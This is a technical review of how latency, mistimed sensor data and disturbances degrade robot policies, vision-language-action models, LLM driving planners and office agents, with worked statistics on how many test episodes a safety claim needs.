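Many training methods are meant to produce policies that tolerate conditions unlike those in training. Some vary the simulated physics from one episode to the next, and others train the policy against an opponent that corrupts its observations or pushes the agent. *RobustRLlib* compares 17 such methods and six standard ones on the same tests. Most training runs used the undisturbed task. The team then froze each policy and tested it for 20 episodes in each condition. The main comparison used five separately trained copies of each policy.

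That comparison covered 20 of the methods and 220 conditions, in tasks that included walking, handling objects, navigating mazes and driving. The team sorted the conditions into four levels of severity. In the walking tasks, for example, gravity was 10% above or below normal at the mildest level and 40% at the harshest. A random policy scores about 0 and a reference policy about 100. Both robust and standard methods scored lower as severity increased, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the harshest.

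The lead overstates what the robust methods contribute, because some of them start from a stronger standard algorithm. Three methods that learn to generate possible futures beat the average standard method by 9.8 points, but beat the algorithm they were built on by only 2.5, with a confidence interval that includes zero. None of the 220 conditions includes a delay. They change gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction and wind, or tamper with the agent's commands. The results therefore show that the lead shrinks as these disturbances become more severe, which may not hold for late data.

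Smaller tests on a simulated hopping robot delayed its observations by 2 to 16 ms or its commands by up to one 8 ms step. The method that coped best had trained with varied gravity, body shape and motor strength, and delay was not a listed target of any of the 17 methods. Another method, designed to withstand corrupted observations, also performed best when commands were corrupted. A method's stated purpose is therefore a poor guide to which disturbances its policies will withstand.

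In another test, the hopping robot's commands arrived one or two steps (8 or 16 ms) late. Its score fell by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes the robot fall over rather than just slow down. The highway car tolerated a delay at least six times as long, so a delay limit measured on one machine is a poor predictor of another's.

The team also combined the delay with noisy commands, occasional pushes, and changes in friction, mass and motor strength. The combination did more harm than any of its parts alone, both for the robot and for an arm that pushes an object.

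Testers delayed a simulated humanoid robot's commands by 20 to 80 ms and counted the episodes in which it survived the full 20 seconds. The two policies with the highest task scores survived only about a quarter of the episodes, so a team that chose its policy by task score could have picked one that usually falls over. A method that also penalises uncertain safety outcomes during training had the best survival rate under these delays.

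### When the camera and the lidar disagree

The tests so far delayed all the agent's inputs together. A vehicle that combines several sensors can also fail because data from one sensor arrives later than the rest. Its software typically pairs each camera image with the lidar scan whose timestamp is closest, and accepts the pair if the timestamps differ by less than a set tolerance. A scan with the wrong timestamp can pass this check and be paired with an image from a different moment.

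In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) measured how much mistimed sensor data harms object detection. They studied deliberate attacks, but a faulty clock can mistime the data in the same way. They delayed the camera data, the lidar data or both in recorded drives and scored the detections by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the software misses objects or reports false ones.

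The detector MVXNet scored 84.1 for cars with synchronised data and 9.7 when the lidar was one frame late. Its score for pedestrians fell from 87.6 to 34.2. Delaying the camera made almost no difference. A newer detector, BEVFusion, fell from 88.8 to 30.5 for cars when the lidar was one frame late, but lost only 7.4% of its score when the camera was. Both detectors took an object's position mainly from the lidar, as Baidu's Apollo software did in the fault tests by Tian and colleagues.

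Part of the collapse comes from how detections are scored. A lidar frame in the MVXNet test lasts about 0.1 s, so if the gap to another car is changing by 10 m/s, a one-frame delay makes the detector place that car 1 m from its true position. For a car 4 m long, the true and reported boxes share 60% of their combined volume. The usual rule for these recordings requires 70% for cars, so the detection counts as a miss. A 1 m error can be harmless or fatal depending on the manoeuvre, and finding out which requires testing the whole driving loop.

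BEVFusion's score hardly changed when the lidar delay grew beyond one frame, so almost all of the fall happened between zero and one frame. The experiment can't show how much misalignment the detector tolerates, because that would require testing delays of a fraction of a frame. One frame may be as long as half a second here, because annotators labelled these recordings only twice a second.

Synchronized sensors can still deliver old data. When both of BEVFusion's sensors were one frame late, they agreed with each other, but the score fell to 9.6, lower than with either delay alone. By contrast, the accuracy of a tracker, which follows each car from frame to frame, fell by only 1.4% when both sensors were five frames late, but by 60.5% when each had its own random delay. Five frames are about half a second, so the tracker was using old positions even when its accuracy barely changed. Its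 accuracy score evidently depends more on whether the sensor data is consistent than on whether it is current.

The tracker also depended on the camera, losing 73% of its accuracy when the camera alone was three frames late. Testers therefore can't tell in advance which sensor's delay matters. They need separate runs with the camera late, the lidar late, both equally late, and both late by different amounts.

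Shahriar and colleagues then replayed old lidar scans with fresh timestamps to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. In one run the car missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. These runs show that misdated scans can cause accidents, but not how often. The team acknowledges that it hasn't tried the attack on a real vehicle and that its recordings have low frame rates.

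### Scoring perception against the present

Ordinary accuracy scores for object detectors ignore processing time because they compare a detector's output with the image it processed. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) proposed comparing the output with the state of the world when the output becomes available. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) gives the example of a slow detector that is still processing the first frame when the second arrives. The detector skips the second frame, and its result for the first is compared with the true object positions in the third.

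This measure combines speed and accuracy in a single number. A larger network may detect more objects in each picture but take longer to report them, and *Towards Streaming Perception* found a best compromise that depends on the computer's speed. The result is in effect one point on a degradation curve, at the delay the detector itself causes.

Later work extended the idea to 3D detection. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, note that a result's age can reach twice the computing time before the next one replaces it. Their tests gave a camera-based detector a streaming score of 0.391, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it ran on a powerful desktop graphics card. The score was 0.299 on a small computer that fits in a vehicle, where the detector processed only about two frames a second.

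Their own detector predicts where each object is heading and shifts its position by the time that has actually passed. It scored 0.353 on the small computer. The team also tried simpler remedies there:

| Remedy | Streaming score |
|---|---|
| Reuse the last result unchanged | 0.304 |
| Move each object at its last measured speed | 0.331 |
| Speed up the network to 3.4 frames a second | 0.334 |
| Predict each object's path | 0.353 |

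Correcting for motion at constant speed helped about as much as nearly doubling the frame rate. Tests of a detector that makes this correction should include wrong timestamps as well as long delays.

*InteractionBench* (2026) applies the same way of scoring to general AI models that watch live video. It queries a model once for every second of video and checks whether the model responds at the right moment. When the benchmark included the models' real response times, the timing accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 82.9 to 45.5 and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 93.1 to 51.6. Three smaller models that could keep up with the video lost at most 7.6 points.

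### Training for delay

An agent can also learn to act on old data. Alves Neto sorts the methods for this into five families, and a tester might look for failures in a different place for each.

| Method | How it deals with delay | Where to test it hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Longer input | The policy also receives its recent observations and commands | Delays longer than the stored history |
| Learned memory | A recurrent network summarises the past | Sequences of delays unlike those in training |
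| Prediction | A model estimates the present state from an old reading | Long delays, and physics that differs from the model |
| Varied training | The agent meets many different delays | Delays outside the training range |
| Safety constraints | Training or a filter limits dangerous actions | Late data reaching the constraint itself |

The benefit can be large. Lee and colleagues combined the first approach in the table with their waiting rule, which holds every reading until the longest expected delay has passed. The next table compares the resulting agent's scores under random delays with those of an ordinary agent and one that predicts the present state. Without delay, an ordinary agent scores 3,228 on the simulated humanoid and 964 on the pendulum.

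| Task and longest delay | Ordinary agent | Predicting agent | Waiting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 75 ms | 404 | 419 | 3,158 |
| Humanoid, 150 ms | 355 | 290 | 2,821 |
| Humanoid, 300 ms | 364 | 370 | 1,144 |
| Pendulum, 0.2 s | 32 | 964 | 959 |
| Pendulum, 0.4 s | 31 | 948 | 937 |
| Pendulum, 0.8 s | 24 | 934 | 567 |

At delays of up to 75 ms, the waiting agent kept 98% of the delay-free humanoid score, while the ordinary agent kept an eighth. At 300 ms, the waiting agent kept 35%. The predicting agent failed on the humanoid but was the best of the three on the pendulum, even at 0.8 s. It has to predict four variables for the pendulum and 376 for the humanoid, and small errors in each predicted step add up. Lee and colleagues' pendulum results at 0.8 s contradict their claim that their method is the strongest on every task.

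Each row comes from agents trained for that row's longest delay, so the figures don't form a degradation curve. The score of 3,158 doesn't show how the 75 ms agent would perform at 150 ms. The scores are also training rewards, so they don't measure how often the humanoid fell.

Under the waiting rule, the agent holds early readings back, so delays shorter than the assumed maximum make no difference to it. But a reading that takes longer than the maximum won't be there when the policy needs it, and the method has no rule for that case. Real networks rarely guarantee a maximum delay, so the tester should send some readings later than the assumed maximum and see what the software does. Raising the assumed maximum makes late readings rarer, but it also makes all of the agent's data older.

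Agents without a waiting rule need tests at delays both shorter and longer than those used in training. When data arrive promptly, an agent that has always experienced some delay may correct for motion that hasn't happened. *RobustRLlib* provides a useful example for longer delays. It trained a humanoid with command delays of 20 to 60 ms and tested it at 80 ms, one control step beyond that range. A test one step outside the range can reveal a sharp drop, but finding the new threshold takes a full sweep of fixed and random delays on the retrained agent, because the old curve no longer applies once the policy has changed.

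## Testing agents that are themselves slow to decide

A small control policy computes a command in a few milliseconds, so a tester can treat its computing time as roughly constant and inject whatever other delays matter. A large model may need a tenth of a second per decision, or many seconds if it reasons in text. Most of the delay then comes from the agent, and that delay changes when someone swaps the model, the processor or the instructions.

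How much a model's computing time varies depends on how it produces its output. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many refine a plan in a fixed number of passes, so each computation takes about the same time. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the part of the model that interprets the scene took about 319 ms on nearly every call. The queueing delay averaged 45 ms but varied far more.

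The time a language model takes to reason in text depends on how much it writes. At 50 tokens (small pieces of text) a second, a 100-token answer takes 2 s and a 2,000-token answer takes 40 s. Models that reason at length tend to write more about harder problems, so the delay may be longest when the situation is most dangerous. The tester should therefore log the time for each decision together with a measure of difficulty, such as the number of vehicles nearby.

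### Why an action chunk is stale by its end

Since a vision-language-action model (VLA) can't compute a new command every 20 ms, it produces an action chunk, a sequence of future commands based on one set of images. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, used Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a VLA that predicts 50 commands at 20 ms intervals. Normally, the robot carries out 25 of them, stops, and waits for the next chunk. Computing a chunk took 76 ms and network delay added 10 to 20 ms, so the first command started about 0.09 s after the images were taken and the 25th about 0.57 s after. An object moving at 0.1 m/s would have travelled about 1 cm by the first command and nearly 6 cm by the 25th.

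Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, give a formula for the average age of the data behind a command. If the robot executes H commands from each chunk and computing takes L control steps, the average is

(H − 1)/2 + L steps

With five commands of 50 ms each and a latency of 100 ms, the commands average four steps, or 200 ms, behind the picture they are based on, and the last one is 300 ms behind. Even a model that computed instantly would act on data averaging 100 ms old. Published delays for these systems often leave out the chunk's length and other parts of the delay too. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), for example, excludes the camera's own latency from its definition of delay and rounds the rest down to whole steps.

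Executing fewer commands from each chunk keeps the data fresher, but the model has to run and the robot has to switch plans more often. One plan may go over an obstacle and the next under it, and a robot that jumps from one to the other makes a violent movement that was in neither plan.

### Real-time chunking

A robot can avoid the pause between chunks by following the old chunk while the model computes a new one. If computing takes six steps, the first six commands of the new chunk are out of date when it arrives, so the robot starts at the seventh. Real-time chunking, which Black and colleagues introduced, makes the two chunks fit together at that point. It estimates how long computing will take and fixes the start of the new chunk to the commands that the robot will execute in the meantime. The model then fills in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph.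 The new chunk stays close to the old one at first and can depart from it more freely later.

Black and colleagues tested this on six tasks with a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, folding laundry and making a bed. They added 0, 100 or 200 ms to each computation, which made the total delay about 120, 220 or 320 ms with real-time chunking. Each method ran ten times per task at every delay it could handle, for a total of 480 episodes and 28 hours of robot time. The main score was throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken.

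The robot's throughput did not fall at either added delay with real-time chunking, but it fell steadily with the stop-and-wait method. Two versions of another method, which averages overlapping plans, made the robot oscillate so badly at both added delays that it triggered its protective stop.

Some of the stop-and-wait robot's loss comes from the waiting itself. It moves for 0.5 s per chunk, so lengthening the pause from 0.09 to 0.29 s slows it by about a quarter even if it makes no extra mistakes. But when Black and colleagues removed the pauses from the timings, real-time chunking still finished sooner, which suggests that it made fewer errors. Its final score was also much higher for lighting the candle, the only task that didn't allow a second attempt.

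The result is good evidence that smooth joins between plans help, but weaker evidence about safety. A shirt stays where it is while the model computes, so most of these tasks barely test whether the robot can follow a moving object. If the robot recovers from a mistake, throughput falls only because of the lost time, but in a safety test the first mistake may be the failure. Black and colleagues also ran simulated tasks with throwing, catching and balancing, where a robot can't simply hold its position. Over 2,048 runs per setting, real-time chunking was the most robust to increasing delay.

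*JEPA-Tuner* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that real-time chunking and its successors lose much of their performance at high latency on a standard set of simulated tasks. The latency tolerance Black and colleagues measured is therefore specific to their robot and model.

The injected delays were also constant, and the method forecasts the next delay from the longest recent one. If a delay suddenly exceeds that forecast, the robot has already moved past the fixed part of the new chunk when the chunk arrives. If half of a 50-command chunk remains when the next computation starts, the robot runs out of commands if that computation takes longer than half a second. Tests of such a system need sudden jumps in computing time as well as steady increases.

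*Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) points out that a system meets the usual definition of "real-time" if the robot always has a next command, even if that command is a bad one.

### When the target keeps moving

The benchmark from Wen and colleagues has what the household tasks lacked. In simulation, a robot arm drops a package into a moving basket, sets a bowl down on a moving plate, picks a bowl off a moving cabinet, or pulls open a drawer in a moving cabinet. The researchers injected latencies from 0 to 250 ms and ran 200 trials for each setting.

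A latency of 200 ms changed π0.5's success by only a few percentage points when targets hardly moved, much as *HOMEWARD* found for arms at rest. At a target speed of 0.1 m/s, 100 ms cut success on the plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at picking up the bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

The tasks differ partly in how much error they allow. The bowl has to land within a 3 cm zone around the centre of the plate, and the plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms. The basket's opening is 12.2 cm wide, so old data matter less there. But at 200 ms the pauses reduced the arm's average approach speed by 34%, and the arm fell behind the basket. The model had learned from demonstrations with still objects and didn't speed up to follow a moving one.

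Letting the arm move while the model computes should therefore help with the basket. The table gives success at 0.1 m/s and 200 ms for three models.

| Model | Arm stops while the model computes | Arm keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 48.5% | 81.5% |
| MolmoAct2 | 57.0% | 92.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 30.0% | 32.0% |

The average age of the data is the same in both columns, so the gain for π0.5 and MolmoAct2 comes from removing the pauses. GR00T hardly benefited. It had already dropped from about 97% on the original layouts to 52% with a basket that started in different places and barely moved. Much of its trouble is therefore unrelated to latency, but a tester who skipped the slow-target baseline could have attributed it to the delay.

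*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) reports that, on 50 simulated humanoid tasks, overlapping computation with movement gave, on its own, a slightly lower success rate than stopping to compute. Training the model on stale inputs like those it would receive in use then added 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points.

Wen and colleagues also offer a way to predict results at latencies that nobody has tested. They treat latency as if it made the target move faster by a factor

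λ = 1 + a · (s − s₀)/s₀ + b · I/H

s is the average age of the data, s₀ is its value with no latency, I is the number of steps the arm waits per chunk, and H is the number of commands it executes. The constants a and b come from test results for one model on one task. For π0.5 and the plate, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. At 100 ms of latency with pauses, s is 4 steps, s₀ is 2, I is 2 and H is 5, so λ is about 1.46. A plate moving at 0.1 m/s is then about as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 m/s would be for a model that responded instantly.

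For π0.5, the predictions had a typical error of 5.7 percentage points, which is small enough for choosing which latencies to test next but much too large for setting a safety limit. For GR00T on the plate task, the fitted value of a was −1.00, which would mean that older data help. The benchmark also scores only task completion, so dropping a bowl harmlessly beside the plate counts the same as a dangerous failure, such as throwing it across the room.

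### Battery insertion with a blurred camera

Slow models also need to be tested with ordinary sensor faults, because one bad image can corrupt a whole chunk of commands. *RobustRLlib* includes a test in which π0.5 controls two simulated arms that insert a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest setting of each disturbance, the model kept 95% of its normal performance under changed gravity but only 33% under image blur.

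The blur altered the images by only 13%. A change in brightness altered them seven times as much but had almost no effect on the score, so the size of an input change is a poor guide to the harm it will do. The 0.33 is based on how closely the arms' joints followed a recorded demonstration, not on how often the robot succeeded. A robot could insert the battery by a different route and score badly, or score well and still miss the slot.

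The way the team chose its test levels is worth copying. They used logs from the real robot to measure an execution delay of 83 ms, or five control steps, and set some test levels milder than this and others more severe.

### Language models as drivers

There is less evidence on language models in safety-critical work, and much of it comes from simulated driving. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave four small open models a written description of a motorway scene that listed the position, speed, acceleration and lane of the car and its five nearest neighbours. Each model answered with one of five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down.

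The team then removed some of these details, added noise, shuffled their order, took away worked examples, or told the model to drive more or less aggressively. They searched the 240 possible combinations of these changes with adaptive stress testing, which here rewarded the search when the model gave inconsistent answers. For each combination tested, the model answered five times about the same frozen moment.

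In the full search, Llama 3.2's five answers included at least three different actions in 61% of the combinations, compared with 53% for Dolphin 3.0 and 24% for Qwen 3. The search reached nearly all 240 combinations, so these figures are close to plain averages, unlike most failure rates from a search. But the models sampled their answers with some randomness, which produces disagreement even when the data are perfect, and two different actions can both be safe.

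Shuffling the details had a drastic effect on the models' choices, whether or not the data were noisy, even though it removed no information. If a tester injects a fault into a text prompt and also changes the wording or order, the test may be measuring the model's sensitivity to phrasing. The original and faulty versions should match word for word except for the fault.

Chakraborty and colleagues kept the traffic still while the models answered, so their study doesn't test delay. They left the largest of the four models, DeepSeek-R1 14B, out of the search because it generated answers too slowly. A car would have had to wait for those answers. Removing the speed data is still relevant to delay, because a planner needs speeds to work out where a vehicle has gone since an old reading. The team suggests handing control to a safer controller when a model is found to act randomly without speed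 data.

A fault can also leave the model's reasoning unaffected. *Alpha* (2026) compared a language model with a fixed script as the planner for a robot arm, in 75 matched pairs of episodes. In the 60 pairs with physical faults or no faults, the two planners succeeded in the same 33. The paper concludes that the language model has no reasoning deficit under such disturbances. But the planners would also agree perfectly if the faults never required a different plan, in which case the experiment didn't test the planner. In the other 15 pairs, where the fault corrupted the planner's output, the script succeeded every time and the language model never did.

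### Office agents and the clock

The tests that deal most directly with a language model's thinking time use office tasks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with email, calendar, shopping and other apps. They run on Meta's Agents Research Environments, a platform where the clock keeps running and new messages can arrive while the model writes its answer. In one scenario, the agent has to ask colleagues who is ordering a cab and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

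GPT-5, set to reason at length, had the best overall score at 42% but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. Kimi-K2 scored highest among the open models, at 21%. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. The pattern is still informative, because a benchmark that paused while the models reasoned would have shown only the benefit of longer reasoning. *InteractionBench* found a similar drawback in newer models processing live video.

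Gaia2 also has scenarios with random tool errors and irrelevant messages. Unlike a tool error, an out-of-date result comes with no error message, so it looks like any other result. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered the information that agents received in two benchmarks of tool-using tasks and found that the agents often passed on the altered information without noticing. The harm depended more on where the alteration entered than on what kind it was. An old tool result is probably even harder to notice, because it was once true and is likely to agree with the agent's other records.

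The office results justify testing timing separately from ability in safety-critical agents, since a capable model can fail on timing alone. But none of these results gives a failure rate for an agent that runs a power network or doses a drug, where a mistake can be more serious than a late cab and harder to put right.

### Freezing the model and its server

Testers first hold constant everything that affects computing time, including the model version, its reasoning and sampling settings, the prompt, the limit on answer length, the processor, the serving software and the number of other users sharing the server.

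The processor's name alone isn't enough to tell how long an agent takes to decide. *RAVEL* (2026) measured a median decision time of 370.7 ms for a VLA on an RTX 4090 graphics card, where the model's developers had reported 226 ms on an RTX A6000. The 4090 is generally the faster card, so the software set-up probably explains the gap. *RAVEL* also reports lower success rates than the developers did, and lists the slower computing as a suspected partial cause.

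Wen and colleagues show how much the result can depend on where the model runs. The table gives π0.5's success at setting the bowl on a plate moving at 0.075 m/s, using the best settings for each arrangement. The trials were run in simulation, and the latencies combine measured computing times with assumed network delays.

| Where the model runs | Latency | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Computer on the robot | 73 ms | 84.5% |
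| Dedicated server over Wi-Fi | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared server over 5G, five requests a second | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| Distant cloud server | 218 ms | 41.5% |

The 5G server is almost as quick as the Wi-Fi one, but the limit on requests makes the robot follow each plan for longer. A test on the dedicated server would not show how the cloud version performs. If an outside provider can change the model or the server without notice, the team should repeat at least the timing tests before each period of use.

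### Charging thinking time to the world

The tester has to advance the world by as long as the model thinks, because a simulator that pauses without catching up hides the delay. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) does this for robots by keeping the target moving while the arm stops and waits. Gaia2 pauses the simulation while the model answers, then moves the clock forward by the same amount of time, which is convenient when the model runs on someone else's server.

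For a model that reasons in text, the test should delay each action by the time that particular decision took on the release hardware. Drawing the delay at random from a log is reasonable for a model with a steady computing time, but here it would remove the correlation between hard situations and long delays. The tester should store each answer with its time, because rerunning a model that samples its output may not reproduce a failure.

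Two allowances that make sense in a benchmark are wrong in a safety test. Froger and colleagues use simulated time partly to keep server outages and rate limits from affecting the scores. An agent in service will face those outages, so the tester should put them back as injected delays. Wen and colleagues extend each deadline by the time the arm spends waiting, to separate the effects of latency from running out of time. A safety test should keep its deadlines fixed, because a real deadline, such as the moment a vehicle reaches a junction, isn't extended while the agent waits.

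### Out-of-date tool results

Suppose an agent runs part of a power network and has to move 15 MW onto a line that can carry 100 MW. A tool reports the line's present load as 80 MW, which leaves enough room. But if the reading is five minutes old and the load has been rising by 2 MW a minute, the true load is 90 MW and the move will overload the line. The tester can give the agent the same number in several forms:

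| What the tool returns | Appropriate response |
|---|---|
| 80 MW, current, with the correct time | Act |
| 80 MW, five minutes old, with the correct time | Refresh |
| 80 MW, five minutes old, with no time | Refresh, because the age is unknown |
| 80 MW, five minutes old, with the present time | Check against another source |
| 80 MW, five minutes old, and the same again after a refresh | Wait for new data or hand over to a person |

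Comparing the first and second rows shows whether the agent uses timestamps, because the reported time is the only difference in the agent's input. A timestamp helps only if the agent also has the current time, so the tester should run these cases with and without a clock in the prompt. The fourth row is the misdated reading from the fault-injection tests. An agent with no second source can't detect it, so a failure there suggests a missing sensor or check more than a weak model.

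An accurate reading can become stale while the agent reasons. If the load on a line is 84 MW when the tool returns a reading, moving 15 MW onto the line brings it to 99 MW. If the agent reasons for 40 s first, the load rises by 1.3 MW and the same move overloads the line. The log should therefore record the age of each tool result when the action takes effect, as it does for camera images.

For each episode, the tester records whether the agent refreshed, waited or acted, and separately whether the outcome was safe, because an agent may refresh and then use the old number anyway. An agent that always refreshes would earn a perfect score if every result were stale, so some cases need current data. Other cases need an emergency that leaves no time to refresh. If the line will fail in 10 s and a refresh takes 20 s, the agent should cut the load at once, provided that this is safe at any load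 the line might plausibly be carrying.

Tests need to step through the full range of reading ages, from a few seconds to well past the point where the old number becomes dangerous. Searching for the failure point by repeated halving can miss failures, because language models don't always do worse as the disturbance grows. In the grid game of *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 was almost perfect with a teleport every ten steps but did worse at some intermediate frequencies. An agent might likewise refresh a reading that is an hour old but accept one that is five minutes old and overload the line.

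## How many test runs a safety claim needs

An agent that completes 20 episodes without failing may still fail often. If its true failure rate is 5%, it has a 36% chance of completing all 20 without failing. A test supports an upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure probability still consistent with the results at a stated confidence level.

### Clean episodes

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in every episode and the episodes are independent. The chance of N clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^N. A tester who accepts a probability δ of being wrong can rule out every p for which this chance is below δ. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^N = δ, so

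upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/N)

For 90% confidence, δ is 0.1. With 45 clean episodes the bound is 4.99%, which supports the claim "below 5%", while 44 episodes are just too few. The claim "below 1 in 10,000" needs 23,025 clean episodes, which take 16 days to simulate at one minute per episode. For small rates the bound is close to 2.3/N at 90% confidence and 3/N at 95%, so a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many episodes.

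The 90% means that an agent with a true failure rate of 5% or more would pass the 45-episode test at most 10% of the time. It is not the probability that an agent is safe once it has passed, which also depends on how likely the agent was to be safe before the test.

Robotics studies often include too few test runs to support strong safety claims. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes one team's protocol of 50 runs per condition on hardware and 200 in simulation. Even with no failures, 50 runs would show only that the failure rate is below 5.8% at 95% confidence, and 200 runs would show only that it is below 1.5%.

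### When some episodes fail

With k failures in N episodes, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

Σ C(N, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(N−j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N episodes fail. With k = 0, the sum has one term and gives the zero-failure rule. Statistical software computes the bound directly as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. The usual normal approximation is unsafe here because, with no failures, it gives an upper bound of zero however few episodes the tester ran.

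The drone that Senczyszyn and colleagues tested succeeded in 95% of flights at its stated wind limit, or 19 out of 20 if they ran 20 episodes. With that result, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. Even with 20 successes out of 20, it could be as high as 14%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives 16.8% for 20 out of 20 because it uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% chance of error between an upper and a lower limit. The figures here put all 5% on the upper limit, which is the only one a safety claim needs.

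Failures during a test make the claim more expensive. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing learned policies, calculated how many episodes support "below 5%" at 90% confidence:

| Failures | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

Testers need relatively few episodes to show that an agent with a 1% failure rate meets a 5% limit, but they may need thousands if the agent fails in 4.5% of episodes.

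### Testing many conditions at once

Each bound has a chance of being wrong, and those chances add up. Suppose a team tests twelve delay settings with 45 episodes each, and the true failure rate is 5% in all of them. Each setting has about a 10% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is over 70%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of conditions, M. Each condition must then meet its bound with δ/M in place of δ, and the number of clean episodes it needs is

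N = ln(δ/M) / ln(1 − p)

For twelve conditions, δ/M is 0.0083, so N rises from 45 to 94 episodes per condition and the whole test grows from 540 episodes to 1,128. N rises slowly as more conditions are added, reaching 151 for 220 conditions. The correction remains valid when the results are related, for instance because the conditions share random seeds.

The correction isn't necessary if the team commits in advance to release the agent only if all twelve conditions pass; 45 episodes per condition are then enough. If any condition is unsafe, it has at most a 10% chance of passing, so the chance that all twelve pass is also at most 10%. The correction matters when the team keeps only the conditions that passed and claims that all of them are safe, which is the usual way to define an operating envelope.

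### CORE-RL and the delayed car

GS and colleagues, of IIT Madras and Ericsson Research, designed *CORE-RL* for buyers who can't inspect the policy they are buying. For example, a telecoms operator may want to check a supplier's antenna controller but only be able to send it observations and receive actions. The bounds above require no more access than this.

The procedure counts an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget d:

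failure = (goal not achieved) or (Σ cₜ > d)

Here cₜ is the safety cost at step t. Combining the two conditions matters because an agent that fails early has little time to do anything unsafe. When the team added noise to the observations of a simulated four-legged robot, one policy's rate of safety violations fell from 97.5% to zero, but its rate of task failure rose from 16% to 86%. Counting only violations would have made the policy look much safer with the noise than without it.

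The team tested four policies on each of three simulated tasks. For each condition it ran 10,000 episodes with a budget of 100, and passed the policy if the upper bound was at most 5%. On a task where a car drives to a goal, the team also delayed the car's commands by 0, 1, 2 or 5 steps, with three levels of command noise at each delay. It corrected for all twelve conditions to keep 90% confidence overall.

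The best policy for the car came from TRPO-Lagrangian, a standard learning algorithm with an added penalty for safety costs. These are its results without command noise:

| Delay (steps) | Task failures | Over budget | Either | Upper bound | Result | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.13% | Fail | 23.35 | 28.88 |
| 1 | 1.71% | 2.46% | 4.12% | 4.62% | Pass | 22.98 | 28.14 |
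| 2 | 1.70% | 2.51% | 4.14% | 4.64% | Pass | 21.90 | 27.87 |
| 5 | 1.63% | 2.62% | 4.20% | 4.70% | Pass | 18.59 | 28.51 |

The policy fails with no delay and passes with a five-step delay, yet GS and colleagues call it unreliable under delay in their main text. It passes in seven of the twelve conditions, and the five it fails have a delay of zero or one step. The figure they cite for this test plots reward, which does fall with delay, so they may be referring to reward, but they don't address the discrepancy.

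The reversal arises partly because the true failure rate is close to the limit. With 10,000 episodes and this correction, a policy passes if it fails in fewer than about 450. The undisturbed car failed 460, 481 and 459 times in three runs of the test, and chance alone typically moves such a count by about 21. A policy with a true failure rate of 4.6% would pass roughly three times in ten. The difference between 460 failures without delay and 420 with a five-step delay is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the delay changed the failure rate. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 41,000 episodes per condition, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power.

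Chance probably doesn't explain all of the drop in failures under delay. Across the three noise levels combined, the failure rate was 4.67% over 30,000 episodes without delay and 4.25% over 90,000 episodes with delay, a gap of about three standard errors. For two policies trained without a safety penalty, a five-step delay lowered the failure rate much more, from 19.5% to 12.4% and from 19.7% to 13.3%. Nearly all their failures were safety violations. The fourth policy's failure rate rose from 13.7% to 16.3%, mostly because it failed its task more often.

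The delayed car may stay within its budget more often because it drives more slowly or less directly and so reaches fewer hazards before the episode ends. The lower reward fits this explanation, because reward in this task mostly measures progress towards goals. The mean cost fits less well. It barely changed, but if the car had merely covered less ground, it should have fallen by about a fifth, as the reward did. Cost per unit of reward rose by 24%, so by that measure the delayed car was more dangerous. Another possibility is that delay spreads the cost more evenly, so that fewer episodes exceed 100. GS and colleagues test neither explanation. Recording speed and distance, or making every car reach the same number of goals, would help to separate them.

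The choice of budget has a large effect on the upper bound. In tests of the same car policy with small disturbances to its observations and commands, the average upper bound was 46% with a budget of 25, 22% with 50, 5.2% with 100 and 2.3% with 250. The team didn't publish this comparison for delays, so the policy might not pass the five-step delay test with a budget of 50. A buyer has to set the budget before seeing the results, based on the harm it represents.

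The pass also applies only to clean sensors, because no test combined delay with sensor noise. Even without delay, noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range made this policy fail in 74% of episodes. And the team trained each policy only once, so another copy trained the same way could behave differently.

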